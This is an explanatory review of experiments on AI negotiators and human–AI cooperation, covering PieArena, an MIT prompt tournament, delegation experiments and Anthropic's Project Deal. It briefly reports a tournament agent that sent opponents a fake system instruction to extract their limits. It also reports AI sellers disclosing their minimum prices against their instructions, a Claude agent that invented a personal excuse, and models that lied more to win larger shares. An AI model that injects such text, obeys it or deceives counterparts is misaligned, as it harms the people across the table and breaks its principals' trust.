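| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 20 of 20 | 86.0% | 12 of 20 |

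Without any aid, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, while six of the 13 models did significantly worse. Zhu and colleagues report that those six no longer did significantly worse with the planning aid, but the averages exclude negotiations without a verified deal. If those negotiations count as zero, the aid lowers Grok 3's average from 81 to 72 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75 to 52 per cent. Scoring them as zero may be too harsh, since a model that agreed to a deal but recorded it in the wrong format would also have failed the check.

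The 13 models are also not typical, because the researchers started with 326 and screened out those that could not reliably walk away from an impossible deal or complete this job negotiation.

### The shape of a concession

In December 2025, Shah and colleagues proposed a way to measure how the two sides move towards a deal, which neither the total nor its division shows. They applied it to a negotiation over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, so a deal created a surplus of $10,000. Their human data came from an earlier experiment by Heddaya and colleagues. For comparison, they ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, using the same model as buyer and seller.

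They fitted a separate curve to each side's offers:

*y* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*a* × *x* − *c*),

where *x* is the round and *y* is the price. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so *d* is the middle of the negotiator's range and *b* is half its width. The parameter *a* sets how fast the price moves, with a negative value for a falling price, and *c* shifts the moment of fastest movement.

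A seller with *d* = $235,000, *b* = $5,000, *a* = −1 and *c* = −3 makes offers of about $239,800, $238,800, $235,000, $231,200 and $230,200 over five rounds. The seller concedes slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again at the end. Older models of concessions could describe someone who concedes early or late, but not this pattern.

Shah and colleagues derive two indices from the curve. Burstiness, written τ, is |*a*| × *b* after rescaling both numbers to run from 0 to 1, so it is high when a negotiator moves both far and fast. The Concession-Rigidity Index is

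CRI = 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|*a*| × *T*),

where *T* is the number of rounds and 1.32 ÷ |*a*| is the length of the period when the price moves fastest. In the example, that period lasts 1.32 of the five rounds and the CRI is 0.74. A seller with *a* = −0.33 would spread the same concessions over four of the five rounds and score 0.20.

These are the medians when the two sides could talk:

| Negotiators | Deal price | Buyer's τ | Seller's τ | Buyer's CRI | Seller's CRI |
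|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People typically split the surplus evenly. Two of the language models tested typically settled at the seller's minimum, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. The results were similar when the two sides could exchange only numbers.

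On Shah and colleagues' index of rigidity, the CRI, AI buyers were much less rigid than human ones, although the paper describes the models as rigid. The AI buyers' offers did centre on a fixed price, which was $225,000 for all four models, compared with $230,500 for people. The CRI can miss a buyer's refusal to move from a price because it ignores *b*. If a buyer repeats one price in every round, *b* is zero, so any value of *a* fits the offers equally well and the CRI could come out near 0 or near 1. Elsewhere the paper describes the CRI as the share of turns in which a negotiator refuses to concede, and by that definition the same buyer would score 1.

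The fixed price may also have come from the instructions. Shah and colleagues ran further tests in which one or both sides had a strong or weak position, such as that of a buyer with other houses to choose from. The published buyer prompts for these tests name $225,000 as the target price, so a model that kept returning to it was partly following instructions. Some AI sellers also made the buyer's task easier by revealing their minimum price early, against their instructions.

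Bargaining power had little consistent effect on the models' deals. Given information about the house and local prices, GPT-4o-mini's median deal was $225,000 in all six situations, even when the seller was in a strong position. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in five of the six, even when the buyer was in a strong position. No people took part in these six situations, so the tests don't show whether people would have adapted better.

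The paper also concludes that better models do not negotiate better. Four small models from one company are too few to support that, and the results from *PieArena* contradict it. Zhu and colleagues found large differences between models, including in basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1, the larger relative of two of the models in the house study, calculated correctly in 5.4 per cent of cases, compared with 99.6 per cent for GPT-5. A negotiator that can't work out what an offer is worth will struggle to find a good trade, so the house results are a poor guide to later, stronger models.

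### A tournament of instructions

How a model bargains also depends on its user's instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested this by holding a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants wrote instructions for an AI negotiator, and every entry ran on the same 2024 model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, and each met every other agent. An early version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

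The researchers ranked the agents by how much they earned, how much the two sides gained together, how satisfied the other agent was, and how quickly they reached a deal. Another language model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs) and dominance (assertive pursuit of the agent's own interests).

In the early version's results, warm agents reached agreement more often in every kind of negotiation. When there were several issues to settle, they also earned more points overall because fewer of their negotiations failed. But in the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more.

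An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it earned little. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It reached many agreements, earned a good share and left the other side satisfied, which suggests that an agent can be warm and still bargain firmly.

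The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on preparation. Before bargaining, it worked through its role and goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away price, the other side's likely priorities, and several possible strategies. Its instructions were also designed to keep it from revealing this analysis. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gain, the 93rd for its own earnings and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction.

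Reasoning before answering helped an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but it may help newer models less. In *PieArena*, a planning aid produced no detectable gain for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which did well without it.

### What AIs reward in one another

A tournament can compare hundreds of strategies against the same opponents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports another 9,840 negotiations between models over supply contracts. This many matches can show researchers which instructions work against other AIs and which cause problems. A company that expects its agent to negotiate with other agents can use these results directly.

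The link between warmth and success is a correlation. Participants wrote their own instructions, and the warm ones may also have been better in other ways. Testing the same instructions with and without a warm tone would isolate the effect. In *PieArena*'s matches between different models, however, models that another AI judged to have a better reputation took a slightly smaller share of the surplus, about 1.8 percentage points less for each standard deviation, and those that lied more took about 1.9 points more. This fits the finding that warm agents earned less from the deals they reached, because a share of the surplus doesn't count the deals that a disliked negotiator loses.

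The tournament cannot show how people would respond, because GPT-4o-mini made every decision to accept an offer or walk away. This matters most for "Inject+Voss", the agent that earned the most for itself. It sent its opponents a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked them to list their offers from opening to final and promised that the agent would not see the answers. Many AI opponents revealed their limits, which a person would be much less likely to do. Even the AI opponents rated their dealings with this agent among the worst in the competition.

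Lewis and colleagues found that their point-maximising program beat another program but led people to walk away from negotiations. An AI that people find pushy might still reach deals with another AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues also began testing the agents with people. The early version reports 1,550 negotiations involving 259 people. With about 200 agents, this came to fewer than ten negotiations per agent, and the researchers wanted at least 100 before ranking them. They found that human and AI satisfaction scores were correlated at 0.54, and take this as a sign that the results on warmth extend to people. However, their chart pairs each person's score with an AI's score from the same interactions. Both sides may have been happier after a good negotiation, which would produce a correlation even if people and AIs liked different negotiators. Warmth helped agents in the tournament because their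 counterparts walked away less often, and the correlation doesn't show whether people would do the same.

### Students against GPT-5

*PieArena* did put people and a strong model in the same negotiation. The people were business students at the end of a course on negotiation. They exchanged free-form messages with GPT-5 for up to six rounds, and neither side knew the other's payoffs or alternatives. Here are the results from the subsets that the researchers balanced for who spoke first and other features of the design:

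| | Property price | Job offer with several terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions analysed | 68 | 40 |
| Students' share of the surplus | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5's share of the surplus | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5's planning aid | In half the sessions | In all sessions |
| Students' role | Always seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |

In the property negotiation, GPT-5 won a significantly larger share than the students, both with and without its planning aid. About 92 per cent of all completed sessions ended in a deal, so GPT-5's larger share did not come with many failed negotiations.

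However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, and the experiment had no human buyers to compare it with, so some of its advantage may come from the role. In a similar scenario, where models haggled with one another over the price of a household job such as a repair, one role would take about 62 per cent of the surplus between equally skilled negotiators, according to the researchers' statistical model. The property scenario may not favour the buyer in this way, but an effect of that size would be as large as GPT-5's advantage. Having GPT-5 sell to the students in half the sessions would have separated the effect of its skill from that of its role.

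The job offer avoids this problem because students played both roles. They took slightly more than half the surplus, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). This p-value implies that their true average share could be anywhere from about 47 to 60 per cent, a range that includes both an even match and a clear advantage for the students. Like any individual share, the figure does not measure how much the two sides gained together.

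The two exercises differed in too many ways besides the number of issues to show that people do better relative to language models when a negotiation has several issues. Students negotiated the property in class and the job offer as a take-home assignment, right after training in how to trade one issue for another. People without that training might do worse.

The result covers only one 2025 model, GPT-5, against students at one business school. The GLEE study also tested people against a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with newer models, and Fu and colleagues used a more recent version, GPT-5.4, in Osaka.

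### When there are too many issues to track

Adding issues to a negotiation creates more opportunities for trades but also gives people more to remember. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, had 32 people negotiate as tenants with a landlord played by GPT-4. The tenants settled one, three, five or seven issues at once, such as the rent, the deposit and whether pets were allowed, whereas Chen and Huang's retailers bargained over a price and a quantity. Each issue had seven options, and participants could earn a bonus of up to $30. The researchers told GPT-4 to maximise its own score and to avoid compromise unless it benefited from it.

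The option with the highest combined score was rarely the middle one. For utilities, including everything gave the tenant 110 points and the landlord 20. Including all utilities and cleaning gave the tenant 100 and the landlord 35, the highest total. The middle option gave them 55 and 65, a total 15 points lower.

Tenants earned about the same share of their maximum with three issues as with one. Their share fell by about one standard deviation with five issues, and by about as much again with seven. The combined score did not change significantly, so some of what the tenants lost may have gone to the AI. The experiment had no human landlords for comparison. But the difficulty probably comes more from the task than from the AI, because a review of more than 300 papers, cited by the researchers, found a similar limit of three issues when people bargain with each other.

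Participants then repeated the negotiations with a display that estimated which options the AI would accept. The display starts with all seven options equally likely. If the AI proposes option 4, the main part of the calculation gives that option a weight of 0.8, its two neighbours 0.4 each and the other four 0.1 each. Dividing each weight by the total of 2 gives probabilities of 40, 20 and 5 per cent respectively. With this display, the tenants' share no longer fell significantly as issues were added.

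Everyone negotiated four times without the display before using it, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people could not forget what they had learned from the display, but a separate group that completed both stages without it would have shown how much practice alone helps. The paper also reports in one place that the display shortened the negotiations and in another that it lengthened them.

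GPT-4 was already old when the researchers used it in 2025. A landlord that calculates as accurately as GPT-5 could press an overloaded tenant harder. It could also find more trades that help both sides, though it would have little reason to share the gains with a tenant who did not notice them.

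## What happens when an AI bargains on a person's behalf?

An AI that bargains for someone may get that person a better deal, and stronger models get better prices than weaker ones. But people cooperate less with a partner when they know an AI is making the partner's decisions. Users are also wary of handing over control. In one experiment, more than twice as many preferred an AI that advised them as preferred one that acted for them.

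An AI that bargains for someone has to learn what that person wants, whereas an experimenter can tell an AI playing only for points what to maximise. Suppose a woman asks an AI to sell her bicycle and would accept as little as $60. The AI needs to know that minimum, whether she would rather have $65 today or $75 next week, and whether she would mind it bargaining hard with her neighbour. She may not have thought about some of these questions. If she were selling the bicycle herself, she could decide when they came up, but an AI that doesn't consult her has to guess.

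The buyer also has to work out why the agent refuses $70. The owner may have told it to hold out for more, or the model may refuse such offers whoever it represents. Models can differ a great deal in this respect. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, asked two chatbots for advice on a one-shot public goods game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 and everything in 54. If a generous person does whatever her chatbot recommends, her partners need to know which chatbot she uses, as well as what she is like, to predict her contribution.

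### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* compared three ways of giving people AI help in the chip-trading game described earlier. The AI does not have to guess what a player wants there, because each player's chips have set values. The 243 participants formed 81 groups of three, and each group played three games with a different kind of help in each:

- The adviser recommended a move and gave its reasons, and the player could accept or change it.
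- The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but could not stop it.

All three used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players chose at every turn whether to use the help or act alone, and the other players could not see their choice. In simulations, groups of only these agents had reached 59.5 per cent of the maximum surplus, compared with 53.7 per cent for groups of people without AI.

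| Help available | Players who would choose it again | Group's share of maximum surplus compared with no AI | Accepted trades per game | Joint surplus per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points | 4.0 | $2.94 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points | 4.6 | $2.82 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points | 4.3 | $3.20 |

The remaining 21 per cent of players wanted no AI help at all.

People preferred the adviser, but groups earned the most when they had access to the delegate. The delegate's 8.4-point advantage is uncertain, however. It is reported as significant in the paper's abstract, but its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because the groups without AI came from the earlier experiment by Qian and colleagues.

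The paper also reports that access to the delegate raised each person's surplus by 2.8 points, or by 4.3 points after adjusting for people who never used it to make an offer. Both figures follow from the group result, so they are not additional evidence. Dividing the group's 8.4 points among three players gives 2.8, and dividing that by 0.646, the share of players who used the delegate for at least one offer, gives 4.3.

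The last step also assumes that people who never used the delegate gained nothing from its presence, but they appear to have gained something. In delegate games, players who made all their own offers earned an average of 21.8 per cent of the group's maximum surplus, compared with 20.1 per cent for players who used the delegate for offers and 17.9 per cent for players in the earlier groups without AI. There is no sign that using the delegate gave people an advantage over others in the same game. Its presence may have helped everyone, or better bargainers may have been more likely to make their own offers.

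### Did people spoil the AI's advice?

The paper attributes the difference between the three kinds of help to a "human filter", meaning that people ignored or weakened good advice from the adviser and the coach, whereas the delegate's moves took effect unchanged. For example, players changed 29 per cent of the offers the adviser recommended, more often making the trade smaller than larger.

But this explanation doesn't fit the comparison between the adviser and the delegate very well. Multiplying the number of accepted trades by their average joint surplus gives these totals:

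| Help available | Surplus from offers made with AI | Surplus from offers made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | $506 | $420 |
| Coach | $455 | $549 |
| Delegate | $526 | $578 |

Delegate games produced about $179 more than adviser games, and $158 of that difference came from offers people made without AI help. People used the adviser for 55 per cent of their offers and the delegate for 49 per cent. If the filter were the main cause, most of the difference should have appeared in the offers made with AI.

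The researchers suggest that the delegate's offers improved the offers other players made. However, the adviser's accepted offers had no such effect, though they were about as numerous and almost as valuable. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest that selection may explain part of the difference. Skilled players who were happy to consult an adviser may have preferred to play alone when the only alternative was to give up control of the move, which would have left more skilled people making their own offers in delegate games.

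The filter explains the coach's results better. Only 31 per cent of players changed an offer after hearing the coach's comments, and players kept their original decision to accept or refuse 96 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of the shortfall in coach games compared with delegate games came from offers made with AI.

Many people said they preferred the adviser because it was effective and left them in control. They also had little reason to think that giving up control would earn them more, because the instructions, by design, did not mention that the AI outperformed people, and each person tried each kind of help in only one game. Their preference also cost them little. Groups earned about $13.90 a game with access to the delegate and $11.75 with access to the adviser, a difference of roughly 70 cents per player, which someone could reasonably give up to keep the final say.

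An employer or a shop might therefore do better to let the AI act but give the user a short time to cancel each move, as the paper proposes. No one in the experiment had that option, so it is unclear whether people would cancel good offers as readily as they revised good advice.

### When the other side knows that an AI is deciding

Players in the chip game did not know when an offer came from an AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* examines how people behave when they do know. In its main experiment, 2,905 people played five one-shot games in pairs. In each pair, ChatGPT could make one person's decisions, and that person still received the money. In each role, the other person made one decision that applied if their partner was deciding and another that applied if ChatGPT was.

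| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most common option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

In the ultimatum game, people offered about 6 per cent less when ChatGPT would respond than when a human would. They also demanded slightly more when ChatGPT made the offer. This machine penalty remained even though ChatGPT was playing for a real person, who lost money whenever someone treated it worse.

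In the coordination game, where players try to choose the same option as their partner, people probably chose the most common option less often because they were less sure what ChatGPT would choose. Selfishness can't explain this result, since players gain nothing by exploiting each other. A person who sends an AI to negotiate may therefore lose out because others find the AI hard to predict, even if they have nothing against its owner.

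Whether the partner chose to hand over the decision also seems to matter. The researchers combined all the decisions into an index that is higher when people act in ways that raise payoffs. When a random draw gave the decision to ChatGPT, the index was 0.65, compared with 0.69 for a human partner. When the partner had chosen to delegate, it was 0.63, compared with 0.71 for a partner who had not. The gap was twice as wide when delegation was a choice, and the reported test results suggest that this difference is not just chance.

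The paper nevertheless concludes that delegation does not make people less concerned about the other person. Its evidence is a separate index of prosocial behaviour towards ChatGPT, which was 0.53 after a deliberate choice and 0.55 after a random draw, not a significant difference. That comparison omits how people treated partners who made the decision themselves. Part of the wider gap may come from people being a little kinder to someone who could have delegated but didn't.

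On average, participants rated delegation as more appropriate than inappropriate, even when it was disclosed. With disclosure, they delegated 38 per cent of their decisions.

### A reason to keep quiet

In another version of the experiment, people could not tell whether their partner had delegated. They behaved much as they did towards a human, with an index of 0.71, even though they expected others to delegate and partners did delegate 41 per cent of their decisions. If people had averaged how they treated human partners and partners who had openly delegated, weighted by how often partners delegated, the index would have been about 0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63 = 0.68.

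One possible explanation is that people give a partner the benefit of the doubt. Another is that asking for two decisions side by side encouraged people to make them different, which would exaggerate the penalty when the AI's role was disclosed. The side-by-side format is unlikely to explain the whole penalty, because Karpus and colleagues found people less willing to reciprocate an AI's trust.

Someone who delegates has a reason to hide it. Users were 3 percentage points more likely to delegate when others could not find out. Their choices were also unlikely to reveal that they had delegated, since a separate group of 647 people, paid for correct answers, could distinguish ChatGPT's decisions from human ones only when they also saw written justifications.

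To make the AI represent users more faithfully, the researchers asked them seven either-or questions before the games, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and selfishness or altruism. ChatGPT then decided as a person with those answers would, and the other players knew this. Personalisation barely changed the other players' behaviour (the index was 0.66 with it and 0.65 without), and users did not delegate more often.

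People rated the personalised AI's decisions as closer to those of the person it represented, at 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 4 compared with 1.54. But 1.94 is still no better than neutral. Seven questions with two answers each can distinguish only 128 types of person, so the experiment doesn't rule out that an agent with detailed knowledge of its user would do better.

### When others might be asking an AI for advice

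Atella-Suri and Kube tested a weaker form of AI involvement, in which people make their own decisions but may consult an AI first. The main comparison used 161 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool, none of whom were allowed to use AI. Half learned that the rest of their group couldn't use it either, while the others learned that some group members might be using it.

In a public goods game for four players with 20 tokens each, average contributions were 9.5 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.4 when others might. That is a fall of 22 per cent. (The paper's figure of 29 per cent measures the same gap as a share of the lower number.)

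The same people then played a game about joint effort. Each of the four players had 20 hours to divide between a private project and a group project. Each hour on the private project earned that player one coin. The group project paid every player 1.6 coins for each hour given by the player who contributed least. If everyone gave all 20 hours, each earned 32 coins, but if one player gave nothing, those who gave all 20 hours earned nothing.

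The researchers had expected the possibility of AI use to increase effort in this game, because a good adviser would point out that everyone does best by contributing fully. Instead, average effort fell 18 per cent, from 12.6 to 10.4 hours. Participants may have been right to worry, because when the researchers asked the two chatbots about this game, Gemini recommended giving all 20 hours in 95 of 100 cases, but ChatGPT recommended giving none in 81.

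Participants' stated beliefs suggest different reasons for the two results. In the effort game, they expected others to contribute about two hours less, which gave them a reason to contribute less themselves. In the public goods game, they expected almost the same contributions from others as before (7.3 tokens rather than 7.8), yet cut their own by more than 2 tokens. Their estimate of what others would consider appropriate clearly fell, from 8.6 to 6.6 tokens, so the prospect of AI advice seems to have weakened the sense that people were expected to be generous.

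Participants who had heard that others might use AI also felt less close to the rest of the group, averaging 5.0 rather than 6.2 on an 11-point scale. However, they answered specifically about the members who were allowed to use AI, so their question was not quite the same as the one other participants answered.

These results are weaker than the headline figures suggest. A two-sided test based on the reported averages and spreads gives p-values of about 0.07 for contributions and 0.05 for effort. The design also mixes AI use with unequal treatment, because people in one condition learned that others might have a tool they were forbidden to use. They may have resented the rule or felt outmatched. Adding a condition in which people learned that others might consult a friend, while they could not, would show how much of the effect was specific to AI.

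Other experiments have not found that suspicion lowers cooperation. The test with hidden delegation to ChatGPT was several times larger and found no drop. Atella-Suri and Kube also describe a 2025 experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which one player in a trust game or prisoner's dilemma had help from a chatbot. Players without a chatbot saw those with one as more competitive and less warm, but overall cooperation did not change significantly. The Bonn result may apply mainly to groups, where people have several others to worry about, or it may be partly chance.

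### A market with real goods

In laboratory games, the experimenter decides what everyone wants. *Project Deal* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which the company's Claude models traded things that people owned. The participants were 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They had volunteered to test their own company's models, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how other people would respond to such a service.

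Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they might sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend. Agents posted listings, made offers and agreed on prices in ordinary language, without consulting their users. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants later brought in and exchanged the goods. Afterwards, 46 per cent said they would pay for a service like this.

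The agents sometimes lacked information that any person would have had about themselves. One apparently inferred its user's taste correctly, but it didn't know what he owned and bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

Another agent, arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog, apologised for a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic says this detail was made up and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. The invention did no harm there, but an agent that made up a reason for refusing a lower price would be deceiving the buyer in its user's name, possibly without the user knowing.

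### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, including the one with real exchanges, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know about this comparison until afterwards.

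People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Across 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the market, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same owner $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

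The price advantage depends on the other side having a weaker agent. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's $2.68 gain and the buyer's $2.45 saving almost cancel, and the price rises by only 23 cents. A better agent therefore mostly moves money from one person to the other. Anyone whose counterpart upgrades has a reason to upgrade too, even though neither gets a much better price once both have. The additional deals, however, may leave both sides better off.

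Nobody lost money because of these differences, since the deals involving Haiku were all simulated. In a real market, people who could not afford the stronger model, or did not know they needed it, would lose money.

Anthropic concludes that its participants did not notice a difference between their results with Opus and with Haiku, but the evidence is thin. Only 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had represented them, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. With so few people, the true share preferring their Opus results could be anywhere from about 42 to 76 per cent. People may have noticed nothing, or a clear majority may have seen that they did better with Opus.

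Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being even. The averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, these averages could easily hide a disadvantage. A Haiku agent that sold for too little and paid too much would produce ratings on opposite sides of 4, which could average about 4.

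Even so, Anthropic's worry is reasonable. Its participants could compare the results of all four markets before ranking them, whereas a customer sees only the deal their agent made. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bicycle cannot know that another agent would have got $65.

### Instructions matter less than expected

Some participants had asked their agents to be friendly, and others had asked them to bargain hard. The instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews, which accounted for almost all of the difference. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay significantly less.

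Instructions mattered much more in the tournament run by Vaccaro and colleagues, but people wrote those instructions to win, whereas Anthropic's instructions came from a short interview about a friendly market among coworkers. An effect too small for Anthropic to detect among 69 people could still matter over thousands of sales.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled follow-up to the first market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded with one another. The researchers later reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. As before, an agent's model affected its results more than its instructions did.

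Participants also ranked ten of the books themselves, which showed how well their agents had understood them. An agent's ranking put two books in the same order as its user's for 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would get 22 or 23 pairs right.

Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents did not know about their users, and thinks they traded well given what they knew. An agent can negotiate skilfully for a book its user doesn't particularly want. A longer interview, or letting the agent ask the user a question before it closes a deal, might therefore help the user more than a tougher negotiator would.

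### Agents that companies already use

None of these experiments tested the negotiating agents already in commercial use, such as Walmart's chatbots for suppliers or the bargaining agent on Xianyu. Karpus and colleagues' finding that people still exploited an AI whose earnings went to an institution is relevant to Walmart's suppliers, who are bargaining with a large company. On Xianyu, buyers and sellers can be private individuals, so the findings on how people react to a partner who delegates to ChatGPT are more relevant, as is the risk that one side has a weaker agent.

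The savings reported by a company that sells or runs such an agent cannot show whether the agent creates value or takes it from the other side. Suppose a chatbot gets a supplier to cut a price by 2 per cent in return for faster payment. If the supplier badly needs the cash, both companies may gain. If it agreed only because it could not explain its costs to a chatbot, the saving comes entirely out of its profit. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know what the deal was worth to the supplier and how many other suppliers had walked away. Reported savings would also omit any loss of trust, such as Herold and colleagues found among suppliers facing an AI buyer prompted to bargain competitively.

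## Is cooperative skill a prerequisite for AI that works closely with people?

Cooperative skill helps an AI when it has to coordinate with people or settle terms with them. Many jobs don't require this skill. Having it doesn't make an AI safe, because the AI can also use it against people. It is unclear whether people would refuse to work with an AI that lacks it.

Calling cooperative skill a "prerequisite" can mean three things. The usefulness claim is that an AI without this skill accomplishes much less with people than its other abilities would allow. The acceptance claim is that people will not work with such an AI. The safety claim is that such an AI is likely to harm someone.

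Cooperative skill here means the ability to find, reach and keep arrangements that leave the parties better off. An AI can have this ability without being inclined to use it for anyone else's benefit. Suppose a purchasing agent works out from a supplier's messages that the supplier is short of cash. The agent could use that insight to offer faster payment for a small discount, which would help both companies, or to stall and press for a large discount. An agent can also be willing to cooperate without being skilled at it, like the GPT-4 agent that never broke an agreement while people broke most of the agreements they made with it.

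### The argument from mixed motives

Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, imagined companies that trade clothes and furniture online through buying and selling agents. Two agents of the same company share a goal, and the company can write rules for both. Agents of different companies have separate interests, but their designers can still agree on a procedure. But Kraus expected a person dealing with a selling agent to prefer a free conversation, which makes it harder to set rules in advance. The agent then has to use its own skill to handle what rules would otherwise settle.

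Kraus and her colleagues built a program for this situation called Diplomat, which negotiated with people in Diplomacy, the board game Cicero later played. Diplomat looked for deals that benefited its partner as well as itself, because otherwise the partner might make a better deal with someone else. The partner also had to see that the deal was good for Diplomat, or the partner would expect Diplomat to break it. Kraus reports that Diplomat had an advantage over its human partners. But the evidence comes from only a few games, and Diplomat may have won them through its moves, as Cicero largely did, rather than through its negotiating.

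Dafoe and colleagues divide cooperative skill into four capabilities and illustrate each with a simple game:

| Capability | Example | Why cooperation can fail | What the capability adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Two researchers each choose a topic, and one would accept either topic if they worked together | The flexible researcher doesn't know which topic the other wants | Knowing the other's preference |
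| Communication | Stag Hunt | Each player fears that the other will play safe | A believable message about what one will do |
| Commitment | Chicken | Each player drives straight and expects the other to swerve | Proof that one player will not swerve |
| Institutions | Prisoner's dilemma | Each player earns more by defecting | Rules or norms that change what defecting is worth |

In the first game, the flexible researcher earns 1 if she works with the colleague on either topic, loses 0.1 if she works on topic C alone, and gets nothing if she works on topic D alone. If she thinks the colleague is equally likely to choose either, D earns her 0.50 on average and C earns her 0.45, so she picks D. But the colleague wants C, and both end up working alone. If she had known this, she would have picked C and they would have earned 1 each.

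An AI doesn't always need an elaborate model of its partner to understand them well enough to cooperate. Crandall and colleagues point out that their algorithm S#, which doesn't reason about what its partner believes, cooperated about as well as people did. More reasoning can even reduce cooperation. When a prisoner's dilemma has a known last round, players who think only a few steps ahead may cooperate for much of the game, but those who reason backwards from the end will not.

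Dafoe and colleagues argue that AI deployed across the economy should be good at cooperating, and they want researchers to pursue this alongside aims such as safety and fairness. This is a weaker claim than saying that an AI needs all four capabilities to work with people.

### Good with copies, poor with people

The best-known experimental support for the usefulness claim comes from Overcooked and Hanabi, the two games with fully shared goals described earlier. Programs had mastered Go and other competitive games through self-play, practising against copies of themselves. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that self-play suits competition because an opponent's mistakes can only help. In their example, a program chooses a move that earns 3 points against a perfect opponent and 7 if the person makes a mistake.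 In a game with a shared score, a program that expects perfect play tries for 8 points, but both players get only 1 if the person doesn't make the matching move.

One study tested how well AI agents cooperate with people in a simplified version of Overcooked, where two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for points. Some agents trained only with other agents, while another trained with a program that imitated recorded human play. Sixty people each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human imitator scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. The statistical test treats one person's games as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.01) suggests.

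Many of the failures involved conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually relied on everyone moving in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the imitator kept to the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's direction when carrying onions. The difference between the agents was smaller with real people than with a simulated person, probably because real people learned to work around an awkward partner.

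Conventions matter even more in Hanabi, where players can give each other only limited hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, a convention no human partner would guess. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

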